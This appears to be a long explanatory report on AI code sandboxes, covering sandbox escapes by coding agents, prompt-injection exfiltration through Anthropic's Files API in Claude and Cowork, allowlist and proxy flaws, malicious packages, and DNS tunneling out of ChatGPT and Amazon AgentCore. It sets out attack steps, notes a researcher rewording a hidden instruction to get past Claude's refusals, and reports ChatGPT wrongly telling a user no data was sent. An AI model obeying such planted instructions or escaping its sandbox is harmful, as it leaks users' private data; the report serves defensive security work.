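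In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the developer gives the code a capability each time they make a tool available to it, so they can list everything the code can reach. A tool is for direct use by Claude unless the developer marks it for use by code. But Anthropic describes these markings as guidance to Claude, so a developer shouldn't assume that they block every unwanted call. Each request is also labeled as coming from Claude directly or from a script, and the application can check the label before running the tool.

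Anthropic does not let code in the container call its toolsets for controlling a browser or a computer, or tools that come through its connector for MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside services.

Programmatic calling also changes the risk of prompt injection. A tool's result goes to the script without passing through Claude, so an instruction hidden in an expense record won't reach the model unless the script prints it. But Claude also can't notice a problem between calls, so a script could send a thousand emails before Claude read any of its output, unless the application stopped it. Anthropic also warns developers to check results from outside sources, because a script that treats a result as code might run an attacker's commands.

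### Files that other programs trust

A file from a hosted sandbox usually has to be downloaded before it can affect the user's computer. When a coding agent runs on a programmer's own machine, no download is needed because the agent shares a project folder with the programmer's other software. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the sandboxes of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Pillar Security, which employs all three researchers, published it in July.

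In most cases the agent stayed inside its sandbox. It wrote a file in the project folder, where it had permission to write, and a program outside the sandbox later read the file and ran a command because of it. Turning off the sandbox's network would not restrict that program, which could use the computer's own connection.

One finding concerned hooks, commands that run automatically at certain points in an agent's work. The agent could write a settings file containing a hook, and Cursor would run the hook outside the sandbox when the agent finished its turn. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, points out that the file was named after a different product, Claude, whose settings Cursor also accepted. As developers make their tools compatible with one another, more files can trigger a command, and no single company keeps track of them all.

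Two of the findings worked differently. Docker, a program for running containers, can have extensive rights on a computer, so agents with access to it could use it to do things their sandboxes prohibited. On Macs, Antigravity's sandbox allowed everything its rules did not specifically forbid, so the agent could use the operating system's app launcher to start a program outside the sandbox.

The table combines the responses that Pillar published with details from Miner.

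| What the agent used | Product | What acted outside the sandbox | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A settings file containing a hook | Cursor | Cursor's hook system | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| A Git folder under an unexpected name (Git tracks changes to code) | Cursor | Cursor's Git extension | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| A project's copy of the Python interpreter | Cursor | Cursor's Python extension | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
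| A Git command on a list of safe commands | Codex CLI | A program started by a later Git command | Fixed in version 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a bounty |
| A task file for the code editor | Antigravity | The editor's task runner | Google lowered the severity |
| Access to Docker | Codex CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI called the report informational; the Gemini CLI team cited its documentation |
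| A permissive sandbox profile | Antigravity | The Mac's app launcher | Google lowered the severity |

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but considered the flaws difficult to exploit, because a user would first have to trust a project containing hidden instructions or fall for another deception. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google had not patched either flaw. It also included Pillar's reply that trusting a poisoned project is an everyday risk for people who use these agents. Programmers routinely download code written by strangers, so Google's condition doesn't seem like much of an obstacle.

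Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of handoff between an agent and other programs, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The fixes from Cursor and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaws were real, but the findings don't measure how often attackers use them.

Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval before an agent creates or changes a file that can trigger commands outside the sandbox. They also recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible, and recording which files the agent wrote. The record matters because a programmer may have good reason to trust a settings file they wrote, but not one that an agent wrote after reading a stranger's instructions.

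The payroll workbook poses a similar problem when the manager opens it, because the spreadsheet program may have a network connection and may act on formulas, as Ramp's did. A developer could avoid this by accepting only department names and totals from the sandbox, checking them, and building the workbook outside the sandbox. The file would then contain no formulas, links or hidden sheets written by the untrusted program.

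## What does it cost to let the sandbox install packages?

Suppose the payroll spreadsheet is in an old format that none of the sandbox's libraries can read, but another published library can. On an ordinary computer, a programmer would install that library with one command. The command downloads the library as a package, along with any other packages it depends on, from a registry, which is a public collection of software such as PyPI or npm. An offline sandbox can't contact a registry, so someone has to either supply the library another way or allow limited network access.

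Opening it creates two risks. The salaries might leave by the route the library came in on, and the library itself might be malicious.

### Five ways to supply a missing library

The provider can install a fixed set of libraries and allow no others, as Anthropic does in its API tool. This gives the code no new way out of the sandbox, but the provider has to guess which libraries its customers will need.

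The user can upload the package. Willison did this in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT's Code Interpreter was still in testing. *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua* describes how Willison uploaded a database library, which ChatGPT installed for the rest of the chat. Willison had to upload every package the library depended on, except three that the sandbox already had. Willison also uploaded Deno, a complete program that let the Python sandbox run JavaScript. To add the language Lua, Willison had to find out which version of Linux the sandbox used and prepare a matching copy on a Mac, which a payroll manager is unlikely to be able to do. Code Interpreter often responded that it couldn't run uploaded programs, but it usually did if Willison persisted.

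The provider can run a registry proxy, a server that fetches packages on the sandbox's behalf. ChatGPT had one in January 2026. Willison found settings in the sandbox that pointed its installers at an internal OpenAI address instead of PyPI and npm. There were also settings for Go, Java, Rust and Docker, although the sandbox had neither Rust nor Docker. Programs in the sandbox could request packages from OpenAI's server but could not contact any other server. By August, package installation no longer seemed to work in ordinary ChatGPT, so this example shows what a provider can build but may not reflect how ChatGPT works today.

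The developer can put the public registries on an allowlist. OpenAI's example for its hosted containers allows PyPI's two domains and GitHub. The ready-made list for Codex is much longer and includes code-hosting sites, such as GitHub, GitLab and SourceForge, and the main domains of large companies, such as google.com and azure.com. A long list saves the developer from working out which sites an installation needs, but it also lets the code contact many more servers.

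In OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, a setup script first runs with full internet access and installs what the project needs, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. The agent then runs with the internet off by default, so it reads everything, including any text written by strangers, after the network has closed.

OpenAI gives an example of why the order helps. A user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub. The report includes a script that supposedly reproduces the bug, but the script also sends a description of the project's latest change to an outside server. If the network is off when Codex runs the script, the script can't reach that server. However, the agent also can't fetch another library if it discovers halfway through that it needs one.

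| Way of supplying software | Who does the work | What code can contact | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preinstalled libraries only | The provider, in advance | Nothing | The needed library may be missing |
| Packages uploaded by the user | The user, in each session | Nothing | The user has to find the right files |
| Registry proxy | The provider | The proxy | A flaw in the proxy could open a way out |
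| Allowlist of registries | The developer | Every listed site | A listed site may accept data from anyone |
| Open setup, then offline | The developer, who writes the setup script | Anything during setup, then nothing | The agent can't add packages later |

### An allowed site that accepts anyone's files

An allowlist controls which servers a program can contact, but usually not whose account on a server receives the data. *Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post on Embrace The Red by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, showed how serious that gap can be.

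Anthropic had recently given the container in its Claude apps limited network access. Its documentation described the default setting, "Package managers only", as a balance between functionality and security. The setting permitted a short list of domains, and the first was `api.anthropic.com`, the address that developers' programs use to reach Claude. Most users would probably take the setting's name to mean that code could only download software. Anyone can open a developer account with Anthropic, and its Files API stores each upload in the account whose key came with the request.

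In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained a hidden instruction. Claude, which could by then search a user's past chats, followed the instruction. It copied the latest conversation into a file in the sandbox and ran a short program that uploaded the file to Anthropic. The program used a key that the attacker had put in the document, so the file went to the attacker's account. The attacker could then open it or ask Claude questions about it.

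A program could make more than one upload, each holding up to 30 MB. A single upload could hold 12 million salaries at 20 bits each, while the slow covert channel considered earlier could carry only 60.

The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused the instruction for a long time. Rehberger thought the visible key caused the refusals. He eventually got past them by making the instruction look more ordinary, and did not publish its exact text. An attacker can usually keep trying in the same way on a private account.

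Rehberger reported the problem on October 25 through HackerOne, a service that handles reports of security flaws. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, saying it concerned model safety and was therefore out of scope. Rehberger disagreed, writing that "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On October 30, Anthropic said that such leaks were in scope and that it had wrongly closed the report because of a fault in its process. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic contacted Rehberger about this after the attack had become public.

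The classification matters because a fault in the model calls for training Claude to refuse more reliably, while a fault in the network settings calls for changing what the filter allows. Changing the filter would stop the upload even when an attacker fools Claude. At the time, Anthropic's documentation warned that Claude could be tricked into sending information to malicious third parties, and advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. To follow that advice, someone who had asked for a summary would have to be watching at the right moment and recognise a routine-looking upload to Anthropic as theft.

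### The same route in Claude Cowork

In January 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that the Files API route also worked in Cowork. Users connect Cowork to folders on their own computers, so it could expose more than a chat history.

PromptArmor's test user connected a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates, then uploaded a Word document that appeared to be a skill, a file of instructions Claude follows to do a particular task. People share skills online, so a user could easily pick up a malicious one. The document contained hidden instructions for Claude to upload the largest file it could find, using the attacker's key. Claude did so without asking for approval. The stolen file contained financial figures and parts of Social Security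 numbers. Cowork ran the code in a virtual machine that blocked almost every other destination, but the attack didn't need to break out of it.

This test used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In another test, a developer uploaded a tampered guide to connecting two pieces of software, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 sent customer records to the attacker. PromptArmor considers Opus 4.5 more resistant to prompt injection, so using a stronger model is evidently not enough to prevent the attack, although neither test measured how often it succeeds. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors AI products for such flaws, but Rehberger had already found the underlying problem independently.

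Anthropic had warned Cowork's users to keep sensitive files away from it and to watch for suspicious actions. Willison, whom PromptArmor quotes, thought it unfair to expect this of people who aren't programmers. Asking users to approve each upload might not have helped much either. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved roughly 93 percent of permission prompts, and that people pay less attention to each prompt the more of them they see.

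There is less evidence about the repairs than about the flaw. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine. A personal blog post, rentierdigital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, dates the update to mid-February and calls it partial. According to a note by Willison (2026), Anthropic's May account of its sandboxes lists the Files API route among the risks the company had missed.

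The same account argues that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox that never contains them. Keeping credentials out is a good way to protect a user's own keys, but it would not have stopped Rehberger's attack, in which the attacker supplied the key. To check whether that attack still works, a customer could try to upload a harmless file from the sandbox with a key from a second account and confirm that the upload fails.

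### When "allow nothing" meant "allow everything"

An allowlist that names only safe sites can still fail if the software enforcing it misidentifies a request's destination. Claude Code, a coding agent, has had two such flaws in the sandbox it uses on a programmer's own computer. The sandbox sends all outgoing traffic through a local proxy, which is supposed to block any site not on the user's allowlist.

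The simpler flaw concerned an empty list of allowed domains. A user who wanted no network access could leave the list empty, but the software restricted the network only if the list contained something, so programs could contact any server. E2B's empty update, which returns a sandbox to its open default, can surprise a developer in a similar way, although E2B designed it to work like that.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16 of the sandbox library, then released a corrected Claude Code on November 26, 2025. The flaw, recorded as CVE-2025-66479, has a severity score of 1.8 out of 10, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025). That seems low for a flaw that removed the whole network boundary for users who had asked for the strictest one. A GitHub user, bendrucker, reported it, according to the advisory reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025).

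Aonan Guan, a security researcher, criticised how Anthropic announced the fix. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Anthropic attached the record to the library, not to Claude Code. Guan argued that most Claude Code users had never heard of the library. A team that relied on the empty list from October 20, when the sandbox became generally available, would not have known it was unprotected, and Anthropic did not tell the team afterwards.

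Guan found the other flaw, in which the filter and the operating system read the same name differently. If the user allowed every address ending in google.com, an attacker could construct a name that began with their own address and ended in google.com. The filter checked the ending and approved the connection, but the operating system stopped reading partway through and connected to the attacker's server. An attacker could have used this, through a hidden instruction, to send out passwords or source code.

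Guan and Anthropic disagree about who found the flaw first and when it was fixed. Guan says it lasted until version 2.1.90 in April 2026, and complains that Anthropic neither gave it a CVE number nor mentioned it in the release notes. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had found the flaw first, published the fix on March 27 and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on March 31, three days before Guan's report. Even by Anthropic's dates, the flaw was present for more than five months after the sandbox became generally available.

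An accurate filter also needs an accurate list of allowed domains, and lists tend to grow. Anthropic says Claude Code asks for approval the first time a command needs a new domain. Because people readily approve prompts, a short list might grow much longer within a day. In automatic mode, Claude names the sites that a command needs, and a classifier reviews them along with the command. GitLab (2026) similarly says that agents can widen lists that companies wrote for ordinary build jobs, which run the same steps each time, in ways the designers did not anticipate.

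### An approved server as a courier

Vercel, a web hosting company, also rents sandboxes for running untrusted code. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) explains how Vercel filters the sandboxes' network traffic. The filter runs on the host machine, outside the sandbox's microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel), so code inside can't switch it off. When a program opens an encrypted connection, its first message normally includes the website's name in unencrypted form. The filter checks that name against the customer's allowlist and the destination's numeric address against any address rules. If both are allowed, it forwards the traffic without decrypting it.

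This method keeps permitted traffic private, but the filter can check only where a connection starts and where it first arrives. In October 2026 the security startup AIR reported a way to exploit that limit. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) explains that AIR's researchers made a digital certificate, a file that computers use to prove their identity to each other. Code in the sandbox sent the certificate to an approved server. While handling it, the server sent a request containing the stolen information to a server that the attacker controlled.

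The filter had identified the approved server correctly, and the sandbox never contacted the attacker. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, said this made the leak very hard to patch. It also means a customer checking the sandbox's connection records would find only permitted destinations.

AIR, which sells security for AI systems, said Vercel needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, and the published account of its position comes from AIR. AIR found no sign that anyone had used the method in a real attack but couldn't rule it out, and thought the flaw had existed for a long time.

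Two months earlier, Tuttle had listed recent ways that code had got past other sandboxes' network controls. Two of them, an empty allowlist that left everything open and a name that two programs read differently, match the two Claude Code flaws. Tuttle concluded that a sandbox's security depends on both its filter and every destination it intentionally permits. AIR's finding shows that this standard is hard to meet, because a customer who approves a server can't easily know what it will do with an unusual certificate.

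### Malicious packages

Access to a package registry also lets strangers' code into the sandbox. In January, Willison asked ChatGPT to install something fun from npm, and it chose a package that draws a talking cow in text characters. The installer's output showed 41 packages added in two seconds. Any of them could have contained malicious code, and no user would have read them all before running the program.

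An installed package generally runs with the same rights as the program that uses it. The library that opens the old payroll format must read the salaries, so a malicious version could too. A package can also cause harm without running. OpenAI warns that a package's README, the file that explains how to use it, may contain a prompt injection. An agent that reads the file could then follow an attacker's instructions.

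Checking a package once is not enough, because its author can release a new version. A recent flaw in Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents in isolation, let an update exploit an old approval. Developers can add kits made by other people, and Docker asks them to approve the sites a kit may send their access keys to. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that Docker recorded the approval but did not recheck the destinations on later runs. A malicious update to an approved kit could therefore redirect a request to an attacker's server, and Docker would attach the developer's key without asking again. The logs did not record that the key had been sent.

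Payton Kennedy, who discovered the flaw, found that it affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic. Docker fixed it on November 30, 2026, in version 0.55.0. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, the attacker needed a kit that the developer had approved once. Developers can reduce this kind of risk by specifying the exact version of each package and reviewing updates before accepting them.

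In an offline sandbox, a malicious package can read every salary in the files there but can't send them to the attacker. It also can't download more code or receive new instructions, so the attacker has to decide in advance what the package will do, without knowing what it will find.

The package could still change the department totals, or leak salaries through the finished workbook or the model's other tools, as any program in the sandbox could. If the developer reuses the container, the package may remain there for the next spreadsheet.

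### Tying traffic to the user's own account

Rehberger suggested that Anthropic's sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The attacker's key would then be useless, even though the code could still reach Anthropic's servers.

A filter that reads only a website's name can't enforce this rule, because the key is inside the encrypted part of the request. Tuttle describes how Vercel's firewall could enforce it. For sites the customer selects, the firewall decrypts the request, checks details such as its path and method, adds or replaces the credential, then re-encrypts the request and sends it on. The sandbox trusts the firewall because Vercel gives each sandbox its own certificate authority, which signs the firewall's certificates and lasts only until the sandbox stops.

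Vercel presents the method mainly as a way to keep a customer's keys out of the sandbox, but replacing the credential would also stop an attack like Rehberger's. If malicious code supplied the attacker's key, the firewall would substitute the user's, and the stolen file would go to the user's own account.

This method lets whoever runs the firewall read the selected traffic, and someone has to write a correct rule for each service. Services also differ in how a request identifies the receiving account. On a code-hosting site, for example, using the right account would not keep the data private if that account can write to a public project. The method works better for a service such as the Files API, which keeps each account's files separate, than for GitHub.

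### Letting packages in and nothing out

Installing a library normally requires only downloads, so a filter could block uploads. OpenAI offers a similar option for Codex, which allows only the types of web request meant for fetching information. The same rule in Claude's container would have stopped the uploads in Rehberger's and PromptArmor's tests.

But the address in a request can contain data, as with ChatGPT's download tool. If the list includes a domain where a cloud company's customers can run their own servers, an attacker could rent a server there and read the salaries in its logs. Restricting the type of request therefore works best with a short list of sites that strangers don't control.

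A read-only mirror is stricter. The provider copies packages from the public registries to its own server, and the sandbox can download only from there. If the mirror already holds every package that users may install, no request needs to reach the public registries. If it fetches missing packages on request, the public registry receives their names. An attacker who had published several packages might then be able to learn a little from which one the sandbox requested, perhaps by checking public download counts. Stealing a whole payroll this way would be slow, but the attacker might still obtain a single damaging fact.

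A mirror also gives the provider a place to check packages. Vercel customers can send package downloads through a scanner of their choice, which blocks those that break the organisation's rules. No scanner will detect every malicious package, and a mirror without a scanner will copy malicious packages along with the rest.

The server itself can be a weak point because it is connected to the sandbox and usually also to the internet. GitLab reports that in a July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw in a package proxy on their allowlist. Tuttle's list of recent bypasses also includes "a trusted package service turned into a relay". A provider can reduce the risk by keeping the server off the internet and having a separate machine copy new packages to it on a schedule, but users would then have to wait for the newest releases.

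### Installing before the private data arrives

Because E2B's rules can be changed, the developer can avoid most of these problems by installing the library, closing the network, and only then uploading the salaries. After setup, the filter only has to block everything, so it doesn't need to check accounts, names or certificates.

The sandbox has to install packages and close the network before it receives private data or runs generated code. Tuttle recommends installing packages during a trusted setup phase and removing access to the registry before any generated code runs. That protects against the agent's code, but a package may also run code while it installs. If private data is already present, the package could send it out before the network closes. The example in Vercel's earlier announcement of its adjustable firewall carries this risk because it downloads the input data while the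 network is still open. Codex has a similar weakness when the project itself is confidential. A setup script often needs the project's list of required packages, so the project's code is probably in the container while the internet is on.

Vercel's example also reopens the network at the end, after the user approves, so that the program can send out its results. By then the sandbox contains the private data and perhaps a malicious package that could send it out. The user has approved sending the results but can't see what else might leave with them. If the provider collects the finished file through its own interface, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, the network can stay closed.

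This approach works only if the developer knows in advance which packages the task needs. An agent may discover that it needs the old-format library only after it has opened the payroll spreadsheet. The developer's software could then start a second sandbox instead of reopening the first one's network. It would install the library in the second sandbox, close that sandbox's network, and only then copy in the original spreadsheet. This takes extra time and repeats some work, and the name of the library still has to pass from the first sandbox to the second. The developer's software should check that name against a list of known packages, because the agent chose it after reading the contractor's tab.

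## Has data leaked from sandboxes whose network was switched off?

Security researchers have got data out of two sandboxes, ChatGPT's and Amazon AgentCore's, whose makers said that programs inside could not reach the internet. Both leaks used DNS. The sandboxes blocked ordinary connections but still let programs look up domain names, and a lookup can carry data to whoever owns the domain.

### How a lookup carries data

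A program that needs a website's address sends the site's name to a resolver, a server that looks up names for the machines on its network. If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it queries a series of public servers. The servers for the name's ending, such as .com, direct it to the name server for that domain, which the domain's owner runs or pays someone else to run. That name server receives the whole name the program sent and replies with an address.

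The domain owner's server receives lookups for any name that ends in the domain, including names nobody has used before. In the payroll case, the stranger could register a domain for a few dollars, and the Python program could look up a name that starts with a salary and ends in that domain. The salary would then appear in the stranger's server log, even if the program got no useful answer.

Blocking ordinary connections doesn't stop DNS leaks, because the program never connects to the outside server itself. It sends a DNS query to the resolver, usually a machine inside the provider's own network, and the resolver contacts the outside servers over its own connection. *DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC* (Mikhalev, 2026) explains that engineers overlook this path because they review a network by listing its routes to the outside, which don't include the resolver.

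Under Lampson's rule, a confined program may call only services that the customer can trust not to leak data. An ordinary DNS resolver does not qualify even when it works correctly, because it forwards queries to other people's servers.

Data can also travel inward, because the domain's owner chooses the address that the lookup returns and can encode a few bytes for the program in it. Carrying data in lookups and their answers is called DNS tunneling. It is slow, but it lets someone outside send instructions to a program in the sandbox and read the results.

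### The "personal doctor" test in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's sandbox leaked data through DNS lookups until February 2026, according to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026). The security firm's researchers first tried an ordinary connection from inside the sandbox, and it failed, as OpenAI said it would. DNS lookups still worked, so the researchers used them to send data out.

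For the main demonstration, the researchers made a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and files and offer to other people. A user described some symptoms, uploaded a PDF of lab results that included the patient's name, and asked for help interpreting the results. The GPT gave a medical assessment in what looked like an ordinary conversation, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the assessment.

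People who build custom GPTs can't normally read their users' conversations. They can connect a GPT to an outside service, but ChatGPT shows the user what data will be sent and where, and asks for approval. In this test the user saw no such request. When the user asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not, and that the file was stored only in a secure internal location.

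Check Point says the model treated its sandbox as unable to send data out, and so did not treat the lookups as a transfer. If that is right, the same mistake also disabled the approval step, which should have been a separate safeguard. The denial has a similar explanation. A model can't observe the network, and its answer is based only on the description of the sandbox it was given, so asking it whether data has leaked is a poor way to find out.

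The same instructions also worked without a custom GPT. If a user pasted them into an ordinary chat, each later message could leak. Check Point points out that people routinely copy prompts from websites that promise better results. An attacker could advertise a malicious prompt as a way to unlock paid features, which would make a long, strange block of text seem less suspicious.

The researchers also used the channel to run commands in the sandbox from outside. The results went back to their server without appearing in the conversation. ChatGPT's safety checks did not apply to those commands, because the model was no longer choosing what to run.

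OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem internally, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. Check Point published its findings on March 30. It is unclear how long the path had been open. Name lookups failed in the 2024 account of exploring ChatGPT's sandbox, so OpenAI may have opened the path later.

OpenAI had restricted more obvious routes, such as the web addresses that ChatGPT's download tool would accept. But a filter on web addresses can't stop a leak through the DNS resolver, because the program leaking the data never requests a web page.

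### The same leak in AgentCore

AgentCore's code interpreter runs each session in its own microVM. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) praises this as stronger isolation than some competitors offer. The weakness was in the network settings. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, originally said the interpreter's sandbox mode provided "complete isolation with no external access".

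BeyondTrust, a security company, ran a program in that mode that tried to contact a monitoring server. The program reported that it could not connect, but the server recorded the lookup. AWS's security team asked for a fuller demonstration, so BeyondTrust's researchers built a two-way channel and hid instructions for using it in a spreadsheet, much as the contractor does in the payroll case.

The researchers then used the sandbox's storage permissions to read three small files of invented data: a customer list, a set of access keys and some revenue figures. They sent all three out through lookups. An attacker might not need a poisoned file, because the interpreter comes with more than 270 outside software packages, and a malicious version of any of them could open the same channel.

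*Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) describes how Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the leak separately. Inside the sandbox, the researchers came across an address for uploading logs to S3, Amazon's file-storage service. A program must look up the name in such an address before using it, so they suspected that the sandbox had a working resolver. It resolved an Amazon name, as they expected, and also google.com. They then looked up a name that contained a test secret and ended in a domain they controlled, and their server received it immediately.

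The table combines the two groups' timelines with the launch date given by Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the leak to AWS |
| September 4, 2025 | AWS reproduces it |
| October 13, 2025 | AgentCore becomes generally available |
| October 22, 2025 | AWS reproduces the two-way version and acknowledges its impact |
| November 1, 2025 | AWS deploys a first fix |
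| November 17, 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has rolled the fix back; Unit 42 reports the leak |
| December 23, 2025 | AWS says it will change the documentation instead |
| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| April 7, 2026 | Unit 42 publishes its findings |
| April 15, 2026 | AWS blocks DNS tunneling in sandbox mode |

AWS therefore launched the product more than five weeks after reproducing the leak. The final repair came seven and a half months after the first report, but only 30 days after BeyondTrust made the problem public. The timing suggests that publicity helped, although AWS may already have been working on a repair. In November, AWS had told BeyondTrust that it had rolled back the first fix "due to other factors" and was working on a more robust one.

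### Was the open resolver intended?

AWS said in a public statement, reproduced by BeyondTrust, that its services were operating as expected. It explained that sandbox mode gives programs access to S3, which they need DNS to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* also reported that AWS regarded the behaviour as intended and advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode, with their own private network.

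AWS's explanation accounts for only some of the lookups. A program that stores files in S3 has to look up S3's address, but it doesn't have to look up google.com or a stranger's newly registered domain. The April repair showed that AWS could allow the first kind of lookup and block the second. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reports that S3's names still resolve in sandbox mode while others no longer do. Storage access therefore never required an open resolver, though restricting the resolver without breaking something else may have been hard.

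The explanation also conflicts with the original promise of "complete isolation", which gave customers no reason to expect even S3 access, let alone lookups of any domain name. Unit 42 argues that such wording directly affects security, because customers who believe a sandbox is sealed give it powerful permissions that they would never give to one with internet access.

AWS scored the leak's severity at 7.5 out of 10, which is also hard to reconcile with "operating as expected". It gave the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop. According to Gebala, nobody assigned a CVE number, the usual public identifier for a security flaw, because AWS had classed the behaviour as documented. A company that tracks its risks by CVE number would therefore have missed the leak.

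AWS has described sandbox mode in at least three ways. It first described the mode as "complete isolation", then said that the interpreter could access S3 and "perform DNS resolution". A later version, AWS's *Resource management*, promises "limited external network access to AWS services" and mentions S3 but not DNS. This is the most accurate of the three for the repaired product. A separate compliance check, AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any custom interpreter that uses public or sandbox mode, so AWS doesn't count sandbox mode as private. The check doesn't cover AWS's ready-made interpreter. Gebala found that this interpreter is also missing from the list that AWS's API returns, so an automated audit could overlook it.

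Nigel Sood, a researcher at Sonrai, found that the S3 exception let a program in sandbox mode read and write other organisations' storage if the owner had made it public or had supplied a suitable link. An attacker can own such storage. Sood used it to control a sandbox from outside and found this much easier than tunneling through DNS.

Sood doesn't call this a flaw, since customers need S3 and AWS can't know which storage each of them uses. It resembles the Files API route out of Claude's sandbox, because the filter approves a service where anyone can open an account. A payroll developer who chose sandbox mode after the April repair would have been protected from the slow leak, but data could still have left quickly through S3. In VPC mode, a customer can limit the interpreter to named storage areas.

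Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Infosecurity Magazine that the lesson was that network perimeters are inadequate for agents that run code, not that AWS had shipped a bug. The repair is evidence against that general claim, because a stricter perimeter did stop the lookups. The S3 route supports the narrower claim that a perimeter protects little once it has an opening the attacker can also use.

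### How much fits in a lookup?

Each DNS lookup in BeyondTrust's demonstration carried up to 60 characters of encoded data, or about 45 bytes of the original. A 200-byte summary, roughly two sentences of English, would need five lookups. A 30 MB file, which the Files API attack could upload in one request, would need about 667,000 lookups and take more than 18 hours at ten lookups a second. Lost or repeated lookups would increase both the number needed and the time.

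The three files that BeyondTrust took were between 153 and 228 bytes each, so 15 lookups could carry them all. At 20 bits per salary, as in the earlier calculation, one lookup could carry 18 salaries. Fifty lookups could carry the salaries of a 900-person company, provided the stranger knew the order of the names.

Short secrets are therefore the most exposed. Passwords, access keys and identity numbers all fit in one or two lookups. Large files such as medical scans are safer, but a model can still leak the important part of a long document by summarizing it. For example, it can reduce a 40-page contract to the one sentence that a competitor would most like to know. In Check Point's test, the most valuable information leaked was an assessment that the model had written, which wasn't in the PDF.

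The personal doctor GPT is a practical example of Schroeder de Witt's theoretical point about small leaks, because whoever wrote its instructions could choose which facts to send.

An alarm that counts lookups would detect the large file, which takes 667,000 lookups, because few programs look up hundreds of thousands of different names. It would probably miss the summary, which takes only five. Installing a single package can cause more lookups than that, and a patient attacker could spread the five over an hour. Records of ordinary connections would show nothing unusual in either case, because the sandbox contacts only its resolver.

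A suspicious name lookup is easier to spot in an offline sandbox than on an office network, where people look up new names all day. A program that adds up salaries in a sealed sandbox has no reason to look up any outside name, so even one such lookup deserves attention. But a password could already be gone by the time anyone reads the alert, so refusing the lookup is better than only detecting it.

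AWS sells a filter that can do this, the Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall. According to Gebala, the basic filter costs $0.60 per million lookups, and additional rules that try to recognise tunneling cost $0.16 an hour for each network. A customer who permits only a short list of names has less need for the tunneling rules, because the filter refuses all other names.

### Tests from inside the sandbox

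On April 26, 2026, Gebala ran the same Python script in all three of AgentCore's network modes, using a personal account in AWS's Frankfurt region. In public mode, the script could reach anything. In sandbox mode, google.com and github.com did not resolve. Amazon's own domain names still resolved, but only S3 accepted a connection.

In VPC mode, Gebala's private network had no gateway to the internet, and connections to outside addresses timed out, but google.com still resolved. AWS gives every private network a resolver that looks up any public name unless the customer restricts it. By then, a customer who had followed AWS's advice to leave sandbox mode for VPC mode, but had not added the DNS firewall, would have been using the leakier of the two modes.

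Gebala then added the firewall with two rules, one allowing Amazon's domain names and one blocking all others. When the script ran again, Amazon's names resolved and google.com did not. Gebala changed only the firewall between the two runs, so the firewall very likely closed the path.

Gebala's test showed that lookups worked, but not that they could deliver a secret, because Gebala did not set up a server to receive data. BeyondTrust and Unit 42 had already shown data reaching a server this way in sandbox mode. It would probably work in VPC mode too, because the resolver handles an attacker's domain the same way it handles google.com.

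Gebala's history of the repair is less convincing. Gebala says AWS had tightened sandbox mode before Unit 42 published on April 7, but BeyondTrust, which had followed its own report with AWS from the start, dates the change to April 15. A test on April 26 can't show which account is right, because it came after both dates. Gebala also suggests that Unit 42 may have been describing what is now public mode. That seems unlikely, because BeyondTrust found the same leak in sandbox mode and AWS reproduced it.

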